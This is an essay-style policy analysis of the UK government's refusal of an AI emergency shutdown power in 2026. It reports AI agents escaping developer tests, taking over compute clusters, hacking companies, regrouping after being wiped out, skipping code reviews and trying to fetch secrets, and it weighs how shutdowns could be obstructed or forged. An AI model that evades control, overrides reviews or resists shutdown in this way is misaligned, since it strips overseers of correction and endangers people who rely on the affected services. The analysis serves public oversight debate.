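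The bill defined superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage British security because it was able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Developing it would be a crime, and Pinsent Masons mentions large fines and imprisonment as possible penalties. The government would also have to seek an international agreement to ban such systems everywhere.

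This definition avoided the main weakness of Sobel's kill switch amendment, which normally required an AI system to have compromised a computer network before a minister could act. A model still in training could fall under the ban because of its capabilities, but it would have been hard to prove what those were before the model was finished. The bill tried to solve this by restricting "precursors", the resources that developers might use to make superintelligence, where these could contribute materially to it. But developers use much the same chips and data to make ordinary models, so officials would have had to decide when a normal training project had become a forbidden one.

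Sobel told MPs that superintelligent AI would be able to copy itself and resist being shut down, making it "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". If so, a kill switch would be an unreliable defence, since a minister's order might come too late or fail. In June, however, Sobel had told MPs that the switch would cover superintelligence being developed in British data centres. The switch and the ban are still compatible if the switch is meant for systems that people can stop and the ban covers the rest.

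The government had rejected the ban before Sobel spoke. Early that afternoon, Figueiredo (2026) wrote in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the bill had yet to be presented and that the government did not consider it the "right approach". But ministers were "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security. More than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to ask Burnham to support the ban. The government's position had not changed when Stan (2026) reported their letter on 15 September in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

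ControlAI was working with legislators abroad on similar bans. In the United States, the independent senator Bernie Sanders and the Democratic congressman Greg Casar proposed a ban that would also have paused AI development more generally until the country had safety rules. Pinsent Masons thought the American proposal unlikely to progress, because it conflicted with the Trump administration's policy and Republicans controlled Congress.

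### Wednesday 9 September: the warnings from Anthropic

By early Wednesday morning, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. A senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, had publicly agreed with him (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives played this down in public. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people had seen the posts by the next day.

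Fortune's headline said Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic, but he had worked there for four months, and the three years included his time at OpenAI, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which counts against the suspicion that he was talking up the company's value. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. His charge of irresponsibility was mainly about the race itself and the corners he expected companies to cut as it intensified. He was in a good position to report what researchers at the two companies believed, though their beliefs do not establish how large the danger is.

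Hubinger led Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Coxon's period was shorter, ending in about four years, and some later coverage confused the two.

The 10% figure was Hubinger's personal judgement, and his post gave no calculation to support it. His statement that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" is more reliable, because he leads that work and should know whether a plan exists. The admission weakens the case for leaving the problem to the companies, though it doesn't show that a British kill switch would help.

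Coxon instead favoured an agreement among American companies to limit the pace of development. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made this more realistic, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. Preventing a global race might even require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Britain could encourage such an agreement, but the companies and the US government would have to make it.

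The posts also had an effect in Washington, where several Republicans joined Democrats in calling for new rules that week. On Wednesday 9 September, two days before the British government refused the kill switch, OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory US safety requirements, partly because some of its own agents had gone rogue. California's governor signed a law on independent audits of AI products the same day, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

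### Burnham at Prime Minister's Questions

Burnham answered MPs' questions at noon that day. Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked about the Financial Times's report that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Burnham agreed that "AI poses risks to our national security" and added that AI could help keep the country safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

LBC presented Burnham's answer as an acknowledgement that followed Hubinger's warning. The answer did come after the warning, but Davey had asked about the missing model, and Burnham reportedly referred to national security rather than human extinction. His answer did not commit the government to a kill switch or rule one out.

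Burnham also said that giving Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI in government, and he invited MPs from all parties to join the discussion. He admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to make the appointment, according to LBC's late-November report *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wanted the government to go further. He wrote to Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, calling for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. Unlike Sobel, he didn't want a ban. He argued that governments had to step in whether the warnings were true or just hype ahead of the companies' sale of shares to the public.

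On Wednesday the Cabinet Office made a case for international cooperation, replying that AI's risks "do not stop at national borders and no country can tackle them alone". It also promised to keep testing the most advanced models and to base policy on evidence. By Friday the government was using much the same point about national borders to argue against the kill switch.

### Friday 11 September: the statement

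The government refused the kill switch in a short press statement from the Cabinet Office, attributed to an unnamed "Government spokesperson" rather than a minister. Nina Lloyd, a political correspondent for the Press Association, reported the statement in an article that the Welsh news site Nation.Cymru published the next day.

The Bill was not the Cabinet Office's own, but Narayan's post was shared between the Cabinet Office and the new business department, as the address on Onwurah's letter of 4 September shows. The Cabinet Office had also answered for AISI on the Wednesday. The government was evidently treating the kill switch as a question of AI policy as well as a dispute over one amendment to the Bill.

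LBC printed the four-sentence statement in full. In the first sentence, the spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that a British block on access to models would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing them. Only this sentence gave reasons for rejecting a kill switch. Its reasoning resembled Baroness Lloyd's argument in the Lords the week before that regulating developers would not stop hostile misuse. The wording did not rule out a more limited power, because Britain could be unable to turn off all AI but still able to turn off one system in a British data centre.

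The second sentence put the responsibility on companies, which had to "develop their products safely" and pay for the security that the technology required. The spokesperson did not say what would happen to a company that failed to do this. Under existing law, it could be liable for the harm in some cases. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which studies how English private law applies to new technology, had found several ways in which a business could be liable for harm caused by AI, sometimes even if it had not intended any. But a court case would come long after the emergency, and the prospect of one does not guarantee that a data centre can carry out a shutdown.

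The spokesperson then promised to continue a "long-term, science-led approach" to emerging risks, including through AISI. Supporters of the amendment learned little from this about what ministers would do in the first hours of an attack. AISI can warn ministers that a model is dangerous but has no legal power to stop anyone from running it.

In the fourth sentence, the spokesperson said the Bill would strengthen Britain's cyber defences and protect essential services, "including data centres". The Bill's security duties are meant to keep data centres running when somebody attacks them. Clement-Jones's amendment dealt with a different problem, which was how to shut down a data centre if an AI system inside it was carrying out an attack.

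The spokesperson did not dispute Clement-Jones's claim that ministers lacked a clear power to order a shutdown, and did not mention the Civil Contingencies Act or Part 4 of the Bill. The statement therefore left unclear whether ministers thought they already had the power or did not need it.

### The BBC's report

The BBC also reported the Cabinet Office's response, and some later coverage relied on its account. For example, TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* gave a broader version of the refusal than the statement in LBC. According to TechRadar, the Cabinet Office told the BBC that neither blocking access nor shutting down infrastructure would stop people misusing the same model elsewhere. TechRadar also summarised the government's view: domestic kill switches were "no longer feasible".

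The full statement referred to blocking access but not to shutting down infrastructure, and it did not call a kill switch impossible. The Cabinet Office may have told the BBC more than it told the Press Association. Still, the printed statement is the safer guide to the government's position, because "cannot simply turn AI off" is a much weaker claim than that no domestic kill switch could work.

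The Press Association's report also loosely described the amendment as letting the state intervene "if a model malfunctions", but the text required a catastrophic risk and a compromised computer system. The report quoted Hubinger and Coxon at length, which may have led readers to think that the government had rejected a defence against extinction, but the emergency power was mainly about attacks on infrastructure and essential services.

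### What the government left open

The government refused to create a new last-resort power for the state to shut down an AI system in an emergency. The word "rejected" came from the Press Association, which also wrote, more cautiously, that the spokesperson's statement signalled opposition. The spokesperson did not rule out every future law on AI or withdraw Narayan's August offer to consider regulation.

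Officials added that the government was exploring whether it needed "further targeted interventions" against the most significant risks, and that any measures would have to be proportionate. This was a weak commitment, close to what ministers had said that Tuesday when they rejected the ban. One idea under consideration the week before had been a power to restrict access to dangerous AI systems, so the government may have been preparing to block access for another purpose while dismissing it as an answer to rogue AI.

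After the statement, peers could still vote on the amendment at report stage. MPs had fewer chances to challenge the decision, because they could not ask Burnham about it at Prime Minister's Questions until mid-October. Wednesday's session had been his last for five weeks because of the party conferences, according to The Spectator Australia's *Andy Burnham resembled an extreme train enthusiast at PMQs* (2026).

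## The government's reasons tested

The government's statement of 11 September left much of its argument unspoken. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Companies can develop and run AI models abroad.
2. Blocking a model in Britain leaves it in use everywhere else.
3. The companies that make AI are responsible for its safety.
4. AISI's research and the Bill's security duties are a better response to the danger that remains.

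The government concluded from these four premises that Britain should not create a kill switch. Even if all four are true, the conclusion does not follow, because a country can fund research, hold companies responsible and still want a way to stop a system that has gone wrong. Ministers would also have to claim that a switch would do too little good to outweigh its drawbacks. Their spokesperson never said this, though it is a stronger reason than some of those in the statement.

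### Models developed and run abroad

The first premise is true. According to *Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, firms with headquarters in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. But a company's computers can be in a different country from its headquarters, and British law applies to an American company's computers in Slough.

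How often a dangerous system would be running in Britain depends partly on Britain's share of the world's AI computing capacity. The government's statement gave no figure. The share must be small, since most of the capacity is in the United States and China, but how much it matters depends on how the emergency began.

Agents that escape from a developer's tests by accident start wherever the developer was running them. The leading developers are mostly American, so the accident will probably happen on American machines, and Britain's small share is a fair guide to how rarely a British switch would help. Criminals, however, can choose where to run their agents. An attack on one British company may need only a few servers, which are easy to rent in Britain, and traffic from Slough may look less suspicious on a British network than traffic from a country where the company has no customers. If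 ministers had a switch, a careful criminal might rent the servers abroad instead, which would make the switch less useful without making the victim any safer.

Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) gave the government's premise some support in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation. They wrote that Britain lacked America's direct influence over the AI industry and the European Union's power to shape markets. But they still proposed a flexible regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development.

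The government seems to have accepted part of this within weeks. According to Smith, who opposed hurrying it through Parliament, the clause the government tabled in October would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. It would reach foreign developers through their British customers. If an energy company used an American model, for example, the developer could count as one of its critical suppliers. Ministers would have had little reason to propose this if they thought developers based abroad were beyond Britain's reach.

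The premise is strongest against the boldest claim for the switch, that it would protect Britain from superintelligence. A few days after the refusal, Andrea Miotti, whose group helped to write Sobel's amendment, nearly conceded this in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, which argued that superintelligence developed in any country would threaten every other, and that only a worldwide ban could prevent this. If so, a power over British data centres could at most stop the disaster from starting in Britain.

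### Blocking a model in Britain

The second premise is also true, but it mostly applies to a different proposal. The amendments were mainly about turning systems off, and an agent cannot keep attacking from a server without power, regardless of what people in other countries do with other copies of the model.

The government's statement was a reasonable answer to one use of the Lords amendment, because an American developer might have obeyed an order by cutting off only its British customers. But the statement did not address the more straightforward use, which was to stop a system running in Britain.

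Blocking a model only in Britain can still be worthwhile. If a model starts giving hospitals dangerous advice, cutting it off in Britain protects British patients, even if hospitals in Canada go on using it. The government accepted this reasoning when Baroness Lloyd proposed letting ministers forbid essential services from using a risky supplier's products. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that her amendments would also give this power to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster. The Chancellor is usually the senior minister in the Cabinet Office, which dismissed blocking on 11 September.

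However, a block does not stop an attacker, so the premise is a valid objection to blocking as a defence against attacks. It does not establish how well a power to turn off the attacking system itself would protect the hospital.

### The same attack from three places

Suppose AI agents have got into an English water company's network and are turning off its pumps. Each agent consists of a model, which decides what to do next, and an ordinary program, which passes the model's instructions to other computers and sends back the results. The two can run on the same machine or in different countries.

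A shutdown order would do most good if everything were running in one British data centre. Cutting the power would stop the model and the program at once. Stolen passwords and any software the agents had left on the water company's machines would still work, and the company would have to deal with both. If the agents had already copied themselves to servers elsewhere, the attack might start again from there. But the engineers would probably have some time to get the pumps running and change the passwords.

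Even in this favourable case, most data centre companies would disconnect the attacker without an order once somebody showed them the evidence. Equipment might matter more than an order, because a company that wanted to turn off the machines might find that it had lost control of them. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports that in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents ended up taking over the group of linked computers that was running their tests. (Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and led safety work at the US government's main AI agency until 2026.) An operator in that position might send a shutdown command that had no effect. Somebody would then have to cut the power by hand, and would need to know which cables or circuit breakers to use. The amendments would have made data centres prepare for this.

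The order would achieve less if the program were running in Slough but the model it called were in Virginia. The program is small, and its owner could restart it on a laptop in another country within minutes. The developer in Virginia could do more by closing the owner's account.

The government's statement best describes the case in which both parts of the agent are in Virginia. A switch in Britain would not stop that attack. Britain would need help from the developer or the US government, and meanwhile the water company could send people to work the pumps by hand. An order to the developer under the Lords amendment would seldom matter, because very few companies would be unwilling to stop an attack on a water supply.

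The third possibility is that criminals have copied an open-weight model to many machines. Say they have rented 200, of which 30 are in Britain. If officials found and shut down all 30, the other 170 would keep running. Agents trying millions of passwords would then work about 15% more slowly. But if the agents were already inside the water company's network and needed only one machine to control the pumps, shutting down the 30 would make no difference.

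Finding the 30 would also be hard, since some might be at small unregulated sites or running on ordinary office computers without the owners' knowledge. The committee noted that Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight models. It treated the lack of safeguards before an irreversible release and the lack of powers to halt a model's deployment as separate gaps in British law. That distinction seems right, since a shutdown power comes too late once thousands of people have the files.

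This case is also likely to become more common. Open-weight models are only a short time behind closed models on cyber tasks, so criminals will probably soon be able to run models privately that are as capable as today's best closed ones. A kill switch aimed at known buildings would then protect Britain less each year.

The narrower power would therefore have stopped some attacks, but very few of the worst ones. The number is unclear because it depends on where attackers choose to run their agents, and Britain's share of the world's AI chips would be a poor guide to that. The government's claim about foreign models is a good answer in the second case and most of the third, but no answer in the first.

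### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, also doubted that a national switch would help. TechRadar quotes him as saying that switching off access to a model in an emergency "will do little to protect you". In his view, Britain would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US".

TechRadar presented this as agreement with the government that one country could not feasibly build a kill switch, but the words it quotes do not go that far. A working switch could still do little to protect the country that owned it if the danger came from elsewhere. According to the article, Kokotajlo saw cooperation between companies as one possible solution.

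Kokotajlo does not oppose kill switches in principle. He told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that "we essentially have to shut down AI development", according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *KI-Forscher Kokotajlo fordert Stopp der KI-Entwicklung* (2026). He said work on superintelligence should resume only when people had found a safe and generally beneficial way to develop it, which would require full transparency, a wider distribution of power and a kill switch.

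His reason was that companies plan to automate AI research. When one AI trains the next, progress speeds up, and people find it harder to follow what is happening and are more likely to miss mistakes. He accused Anthropic, OpenAI, X and Google of "safety washing" because they asked for a few outside auditors while saying almost nothing about slowing or stopping this process.

This makes Kokotajlo an awkward ally for the government. He thought a British switch was far too little and wanted something much more drastic than anything in the amendments. He used the weakness of national action, which the government gave as a reason to decline a new power, to argue for controlling the companies at their source.

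How much his objection counts against the amendments depends on the emergency. If a superintelligent system in California had already overpowered the people trying to control it, turning off servers in Slough would be futile. Christiano, who thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, said in the first of three public lectures that people who tried to stop the AI systems after a takeover would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. But the wording of the amendments was mostly about attacks on infrastructure, which can be catastrophic for a country without ending human control of the world. Agents like those that attacked Hugging Face still depended on particular machines that somebody could turn off.

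If the worst danger comes from American companies, what Britain can persuade the United States to do matters more than what it installs in its own data centres. Kokotajlo doesn't mention diplomacy in the remarks TechRadar quotes, but others argued for it. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argued that Britain could use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to lead on preventing a loss of control over AI, but would need the support of the United States and China. Ritchie and colleagues had described Britain's international leverage as limited, even though it had got both countries to sign a declaration on AI safety in 2023.

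Diplomacy can't replace an emergency power in every case, because governments may take years to agree a treaty and the water company needs its pumps back tonight. A more modest agreement would help sooner: the British and American governments could agree in advance whom to call, what evidence each would accept and how quickly a developer would have to close an account. In the case of the model in Virginia, this would help Britain more than a kill switch.

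### The companies' responsibility

The third premise, that companies are responsible for the safety of their products, is hard to dispute. A developer knows its model better than any minister does and can usually stop it sooner. It also makes sense for the companies that profit from AI to pay for its security.

But the premise doesn't settle who decides when a company and the government disagree. The committee of MPs pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company assessments of safety differ. A developer that withdraws a popular model loses money every hour, and it may sincerely believe that officials are exaggerating. If it is wrong, the water company's customers suffer the consequences. In other industries, Britain doesn't leave such decisions to the business. Restaurants are responsible for serving safe food, but councils can still have a dangerous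 kitchen closed.

The summer's incidents also showed how slowly the public may learn that a company has a problem. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name was published, OpenAI's agents began to break loose in May, reached the internet soon afterwards and were hacking other companies by July. In their account, OpenAI disclosed this at the end of July, and the public learned in August that events had been much worse than the first announcements implied. The three writers have campaigned for years against building superintelligence, and they do not give a date for when OpenAI's staff noticed. But if the dates are right, a minister who relied on public announcements would have known nothing about the agents for most of the time they were loose.

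Ministers could fairly reply that they would be no better at spotting the danger. They would rely on the developer or AISI to explain what the system was doing, and a nervous minister might close a data centre because of a misunderstanding. This is a stronger reason to give ministers expert advisers and make companies report incidents than to leave the decision with the company, whose directors do not answer to the people at risk. The committee concluded that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, had to decide which risks society should accept.

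Nor does the premise help against a criminal with a private copy of an open-weight model.

### Research and better security

The government's best argument is in its last premise, though the spokesperson did not spell it out. Good security protects the water company wherever the attack comes from. If the company keeps its pump controls on a separate network, the agents will have trouble reaching them from Slough, from Virginia or from 200 rented machines. A kill switch would help against the attack from Slough and perhaps slightly against the one from rented machines. If ministers could have only one of the two, they should choose security.

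The government probably does not have to choose between better security and a shutdown power. The Bill would impose its security duties with or without the power, and the extra cost of preparing some large data centres for a shutdown order is unlikely to leave water companies with less to spend on their networks. Security also sometimes fails, however well a company prepares, so the government would still need a way to shut AI down.

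AISI's research is also limited because the institute might not have the facts that ministers needed during an attack. One amendment that MPs debated in June would have required the national cyber incident team to send AISI technical information within 72 hours about any reported incident that materially involved machine learning, according to Westminster Brief. Information that took three days to arrive would be much too late to help ministers decide whether to order a shutdown, though it would be soon enough for research.

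Research on AI can improve security too. Models are now good at finding flaws in software, and a company that learns about a flaw early can repair it before a criminal uses it. The MPs' report added that discovering a flaw protects a service only if somebody can identify the systems affected and install the repair. Large organisations often run old software that they are afraid to change, so even if an attacker's model and a defender's model found the same flaw on the same day, the attacker could still have weeks to use it.

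By October the government evidently thought the Bill needed more on AI. Telecompaper reports that the amendment of 19 October was meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. The amendment would fill part of the information gap, but learning from an attack does not stop that attack. The committee counted the lack of compulsory incident reports and the lack of a power to halt deployment as two of ten critical gaps, and judged that no single approach would be enough.

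### What a shutdown order might cost

The spokesperson could have made a stronger case from the practical problems of using a switch, none of which appeared in the statement.

Officials may discover an attack too late for a shutdown to help. Mondaq reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged about 70,000 messages and files before anybody noticed. Autonomous systems fail in unintuitive ways, which people can easily miss, according to written evidence that UK Parliament published during the Commons committee stage. A theft of data might go undetected for months. By then the thief would have the files, and closing the data centre would only prevent the next theft. The emergency power would be most useful against an attack that is obvious and still under way, such as one on a water company's pumps.

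Turning off the machines can also make an investigation harder. A computer loses the contents of its working memory when the power goes off, and these may be the only record of what the agents were doing and where else they had spread, so investigators will want to copy them first if they have time. A shutdown does not fix the underlying fault either. Yudkowsky and his co-authors cite a description of several secret groups of agents that formed over the summer, each starting afresh after the last had been wiped out. If that is accurate, turning off one group would not have stopped the same model from producing another. The amendments' rules on reopening a site dealt with this risk sensibly.

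A shutdown order could also harm other users of the same data centre. A large commercial site may hold a hospital's records and a bank's payment systems in the same building as the agents. In June, Dame Chi Onwurah reminded MPs of the previous October's outage at Amazon's cloud business as an example of the harm that dependence on a few suppliers can cause. Closing a whole building could have effects similar to that outage or the heatwave failures of July 2022. Even if the order were lawful, it could leave doctors unable to open patients' scans.

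The harm would be much smaller if the operator could turn off one customer's machines and leave the rest running. This is simple when the customer rents a locked cage of its own servers, but harder in a cloud data centre, where one physical machine may run several customers' work and software moves that work between machines. It is unclear how long an ordinary British site would take to isolate one customer whose agents were trying to hide. A minister would seldom need to close a building if isolation took ten minutes, but closing it might be the only option if isolation took two days. Ministers could ask a few operators to test this.

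Officials might also close the wrong site. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so an attack that seems to come from a server in Slough may come from a computer abroad, and the company in Slough may be another victim. Closing its data centre would interrupt the attack only until the attackers switched to another hijacked computer.

How certain a minister would need to be before closing a building depends on how much damage the order could still prevent. As a rough illustration, suppose that closing it for a day would cost its other customers £50 million, an invented figure, and that the attack would do £1.6 billion of damage, the lower estimate Victoria Collins gave MPs for the 2025 cyber-attack on Jaguar Land Rover. If the order would prevent all of that damage, it would be worth giving even if the chance that the attack depended on that building were only about 3%. If officials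 noticed the attack after nine-tenths of the damage had happened, the order could save only £160 million, and the chance would have to be at least about 31%. Late discovery therefore makes mistaken use more of a worry, because weak evidence that would have justified the order earlier no longer does.

The calculation leaves out deaths, which could result from closing a building or from leaving it open. A minister might reasonably refuse to close a building on a 31% chance if it served an intensive care unit, and might reasonably close an ordinary one on a 1% chance if the agents were poisoning the water. The amendments would have required "reasonable grounds" to believe that an emergency existed, which gives a minister little help with such a choice. Guidance written in advance, with examples, would help more.

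A switch might also make AI companies more reluctant to offer their models in Britain. According to Smith, the Centre for the Governance of AI found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. The European Union has stricter AI laws, so its higher figure suggests that regulation has some effect, though companies also delay releases for other reasons. A power that ministers might never use would probably deter fewer companies than rules that applied every day. The Lords version would have carried a greater risk of deterring companies than the other version, because it put duties on the companies themselves.

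The last practical problem is that a hostile state might forge a shutdown order. Agents that had taken over the building's systems could also block or delete a genuine one. Extra checks make an order harder to forge but easier to obstruct.

A remote control that cut the power automatically would be fast, but anyone who broke into it could cut power to every building it served. A safer design would rely on people. The minister's office would telephone the data centre, an engineer would ring back on a number agreed beforehand and check a code, and two members of staff would turn off the right machines by hand. This would take a few minutes longer, but an attacker would have to deceive several people in each building.

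The government could run shutdown exercises with willing companies without a new law. These exercises would show whether staff at a real site could tell a forged order from a genuine one, and how long they took to carry out the genuine one.

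## Mid-September to December 2026: the reaction and the fate of the proposal

On 5 December 2026 the Bill was still not law. Peers had added a government-written clause on AI incidents, but it was about learning from accidents rather than stopping them. Ministers' language had changed more than the law had. In September Burnham's government had said that Britain could not simply turn AI off, but by the end of November he wanted an international agreement that people must be able to "step in" when AI goes wrong.

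### The plans of 12 October

A month after the refusal, Kanishka Narayan used a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), to announce the government's plans for dealing with dangerous AI. In September, the government's spokesperson had put the responsibility for safety on the companies, but Narayan said that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks.

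The nearest thing to an emergency power was a plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. Officials would have to quickly identify what had gone wrong, contain the danger and help the people affected. The National Cyber Security Centre, AISI and the digital department were working on the details. A good plan may be enough if the company hosting the agent cooperates, but Narayan did not explain how officials would contain the agent if the company refused. Containing an agent usually means disconnecting something, so the planners will face the legal problem that the amendments were meant to solve. If an agent hosted in Slough were attacking a hospital, officials would have to rely on the untested Civil Contingencies Act and, once the Bill is law, on Part 4, which might not cover such a case.

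Narayan was also "considering" how the Bill could protect essential services against a loss of control over AI. The examples in the statement were identifying near misses, reducing the risk from AI across organisations and sharing lessons from incidents. These measures might prevent some attacks but would not stop one already under way.

Much of the rest was ordinary cyber security. Two pilot schemes had used AI to find and deal with 1,352 flaws in the software of 18 government departments, and Narayan announced an urgent extension of the work. This fitted the best argument for the refusal, since repairing a flaw protects a service wherever the attacker is. It is hard to judge how much the pilots achieved, because nobody knew how many flaws were left.

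In a bolder speech that day, Narayan said that a major cyber-attack on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable" and that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He asked AI companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but AISI has no power to stop a release.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told ITPro that the package had "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Even its most modest idea, a duty to report incidents, might apply only to the victims. That would be a serious weakness in an emergency, because the developer can often see which model is behind an attack and what else that model is doing, while a hospital that finds its records locked usually cannot.

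Cybersecurity companies disagreed about how far the law should go. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that a senior technologist at Okta, whose software manages logins for organisations, wanted Parliament to consider kill switches in the Bill, while Palo Alto Networks warned against heavy regulation.

### The Lords in October

The kill switch was one of many proposals before peers. Lord Birt wanted to replace the Bill's 12 regulators with a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which could recommend bringing new sectors under the rules as threats appeared. Lord Holmes, who had once proposed a single regulator for AI, supported the idea and had tabled 48 amendments of his own, according to Mondaq. A single regulator might have made an emergency simpler to handle, since ministers would not have had to work out which one was responsible. But it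 would not have given anyone the authority to order a shutdown, and the government resisted the idea.

Holmes was also worried that the government's own amendments on risky suppliers could force companies to send technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing them. That would give the Cabinet Office, which had turned down a power to shut AI down in an emergency, considerable influence over who could supply it.

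The government tabled its clause on AI incidents on 19 October, just before the Bill's report stage in the Lords. Smith complained that this was the last stage for substantial amendments and that the debate due on 26 October would probably be the only real chance to examine the clause. The complaint has some merit, because the Commons and the Grand Committee had both finished their detailed work without seeing it. But many of the people affected had been asking for something like it since the summer.

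*British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that peers defeated the government twice that month, voting for regular reviews of whether the legislation was fit for purpose and for a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security. Neither vote was about shutting down AI, so the kill switch must either have been defeated or never been put to a vote. The government's clause probably made it harder to win support for the switch, because peers who only wanted the Bill to deal with AI could now vote for that without defying ministers.

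### What the new clause does

After the Lords added the clause, Jack Miller described it in *Cyber security*, an opinion article for LBC. Miller, whose security company HelmGuard uses AI agents, wrote that it lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Telecompaper described its purpose similarly. Smith's account of inspections, compulsory tests and penalties sounds much more drastic. The two descriptions may still be compatible, because inspections and tests are ways of gathering information, and a government that demands information usually needs a penalty for companies that withhold it. How intrusive the clause is in practice will depend on the later regulations.

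The clause does not let a minister turn anything off in any of these accounts. If an AI agent in a Slough data centre escaped its owner's control and broke into a hospital's network, the government could use the clause to find out how the agent escaped and whether others might do the same. The government would still need another power to make the data centre disconnect the servers.

The clause may be less useful against criminals. If a criminal sends an agent into the hospital's network and it does what the criminal wants, nobody has lost control of it. On Miller's description, the incident might fall outside the clause, although the hospital would suffer the same harm. The kill switch amendments avoided this problem by covering AI that acted on a person's instructions as well as AI that acted by itself.

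Miller's main objection was that "you can't lose oversight you never had". This is fairly weak legally because the proposal covers loss of "oversight or control", and an agent that breaks into a hospital against its owner's wishes is out of control whether or not the owner was watching. Regulations could also make clear that failing to supervise an agent counts as a loss of oversight.

His other objection, that companies would not have to report near misses, is better. HelmGuard had found its own agents changing colleagues' code and skipping required reviews. One had tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. Because the attempt caused no incident, HelmGuard would not have to report it. The government could learn as much from that near miss as from a successful theft, with less harm to the victim. Narayan had said in October that the Bill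 might cover near misses, but Miller wrote in late November that companies would report them voluntarily, if at all. Miller's company would probably benefit from tougher rules on monitoring agents, but that does not make the example less useful.

### The Commons on 24 November

MPs considered the Lords' changes on 24 November. When Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of an incident that the AI clause would capture, he replied, according to Miller, that he might have to write to her. The Hugging Face attack would have been an obvious answer, since many people saw it as the reason for the clause. Perhaps the minister was unsure whether the Bill covered a company like Hugging Face, which hosts models rather than running a hospital or a power station. The exchange gave some support to Smith's complaint that Parliament was passing the clause without examining it properly.

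The Bill is still before Parliament. The Lords are due to consider it again on 7 December, which would be unnecessary if MPs had accepted all their changes. So the government probably used its majority to remove or rewrite at least one of the amendments on which peers had defeated it.

At this stage the two Houses normally consider only the points on which they still disagree. To table the kill switch again, Clement-Jones would have to connect it to a change still in dispute. Anyone who wants the power will most likely need another bill.

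The Lords National Resilience Committee, which had questioned ministers about emergency powers in July, published its report eight days before the Commons debate. Martin reports that the committee thought the Bill "would provide useful baseline requirements" but that "its scope is limited". It said the government appeared complacent, and urged ministers to bring more organisations under the rules and give regulators the resources to enforce them. Critics had already pointed out that the Bill left out most of the public sector. The Bill's scope matters for the refusal because the government had offered the Bill's security duties in September as part of its answer to dangerous AI, and those duties protect only the organisations that have to follow them.

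### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On 27 November the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, announced that some of its online services were disrupted, and it later confirmed a cyber-attack. On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, that the speed and nature of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. The government had not named the attackers or the tools, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* warned readers not to treat Burnham's assessment as a completed forensic finding. Without knowing where the attackers ran their AI, nobody can tell whether a kill switch would have helped.

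The government did carry out a different kind of shutdown, which required no new power because the systems were its own. Burnham said that the government had been "prepared for this scenario" and had taken services offline as a precaution, LBC reports. Benefits and pensions continued, and there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data. But even this limited shutdown, of systems that the government understood, prevented some people from attending appointments or reporting a change in their circumstances, and the department had to promise not to cut their payments as a result.

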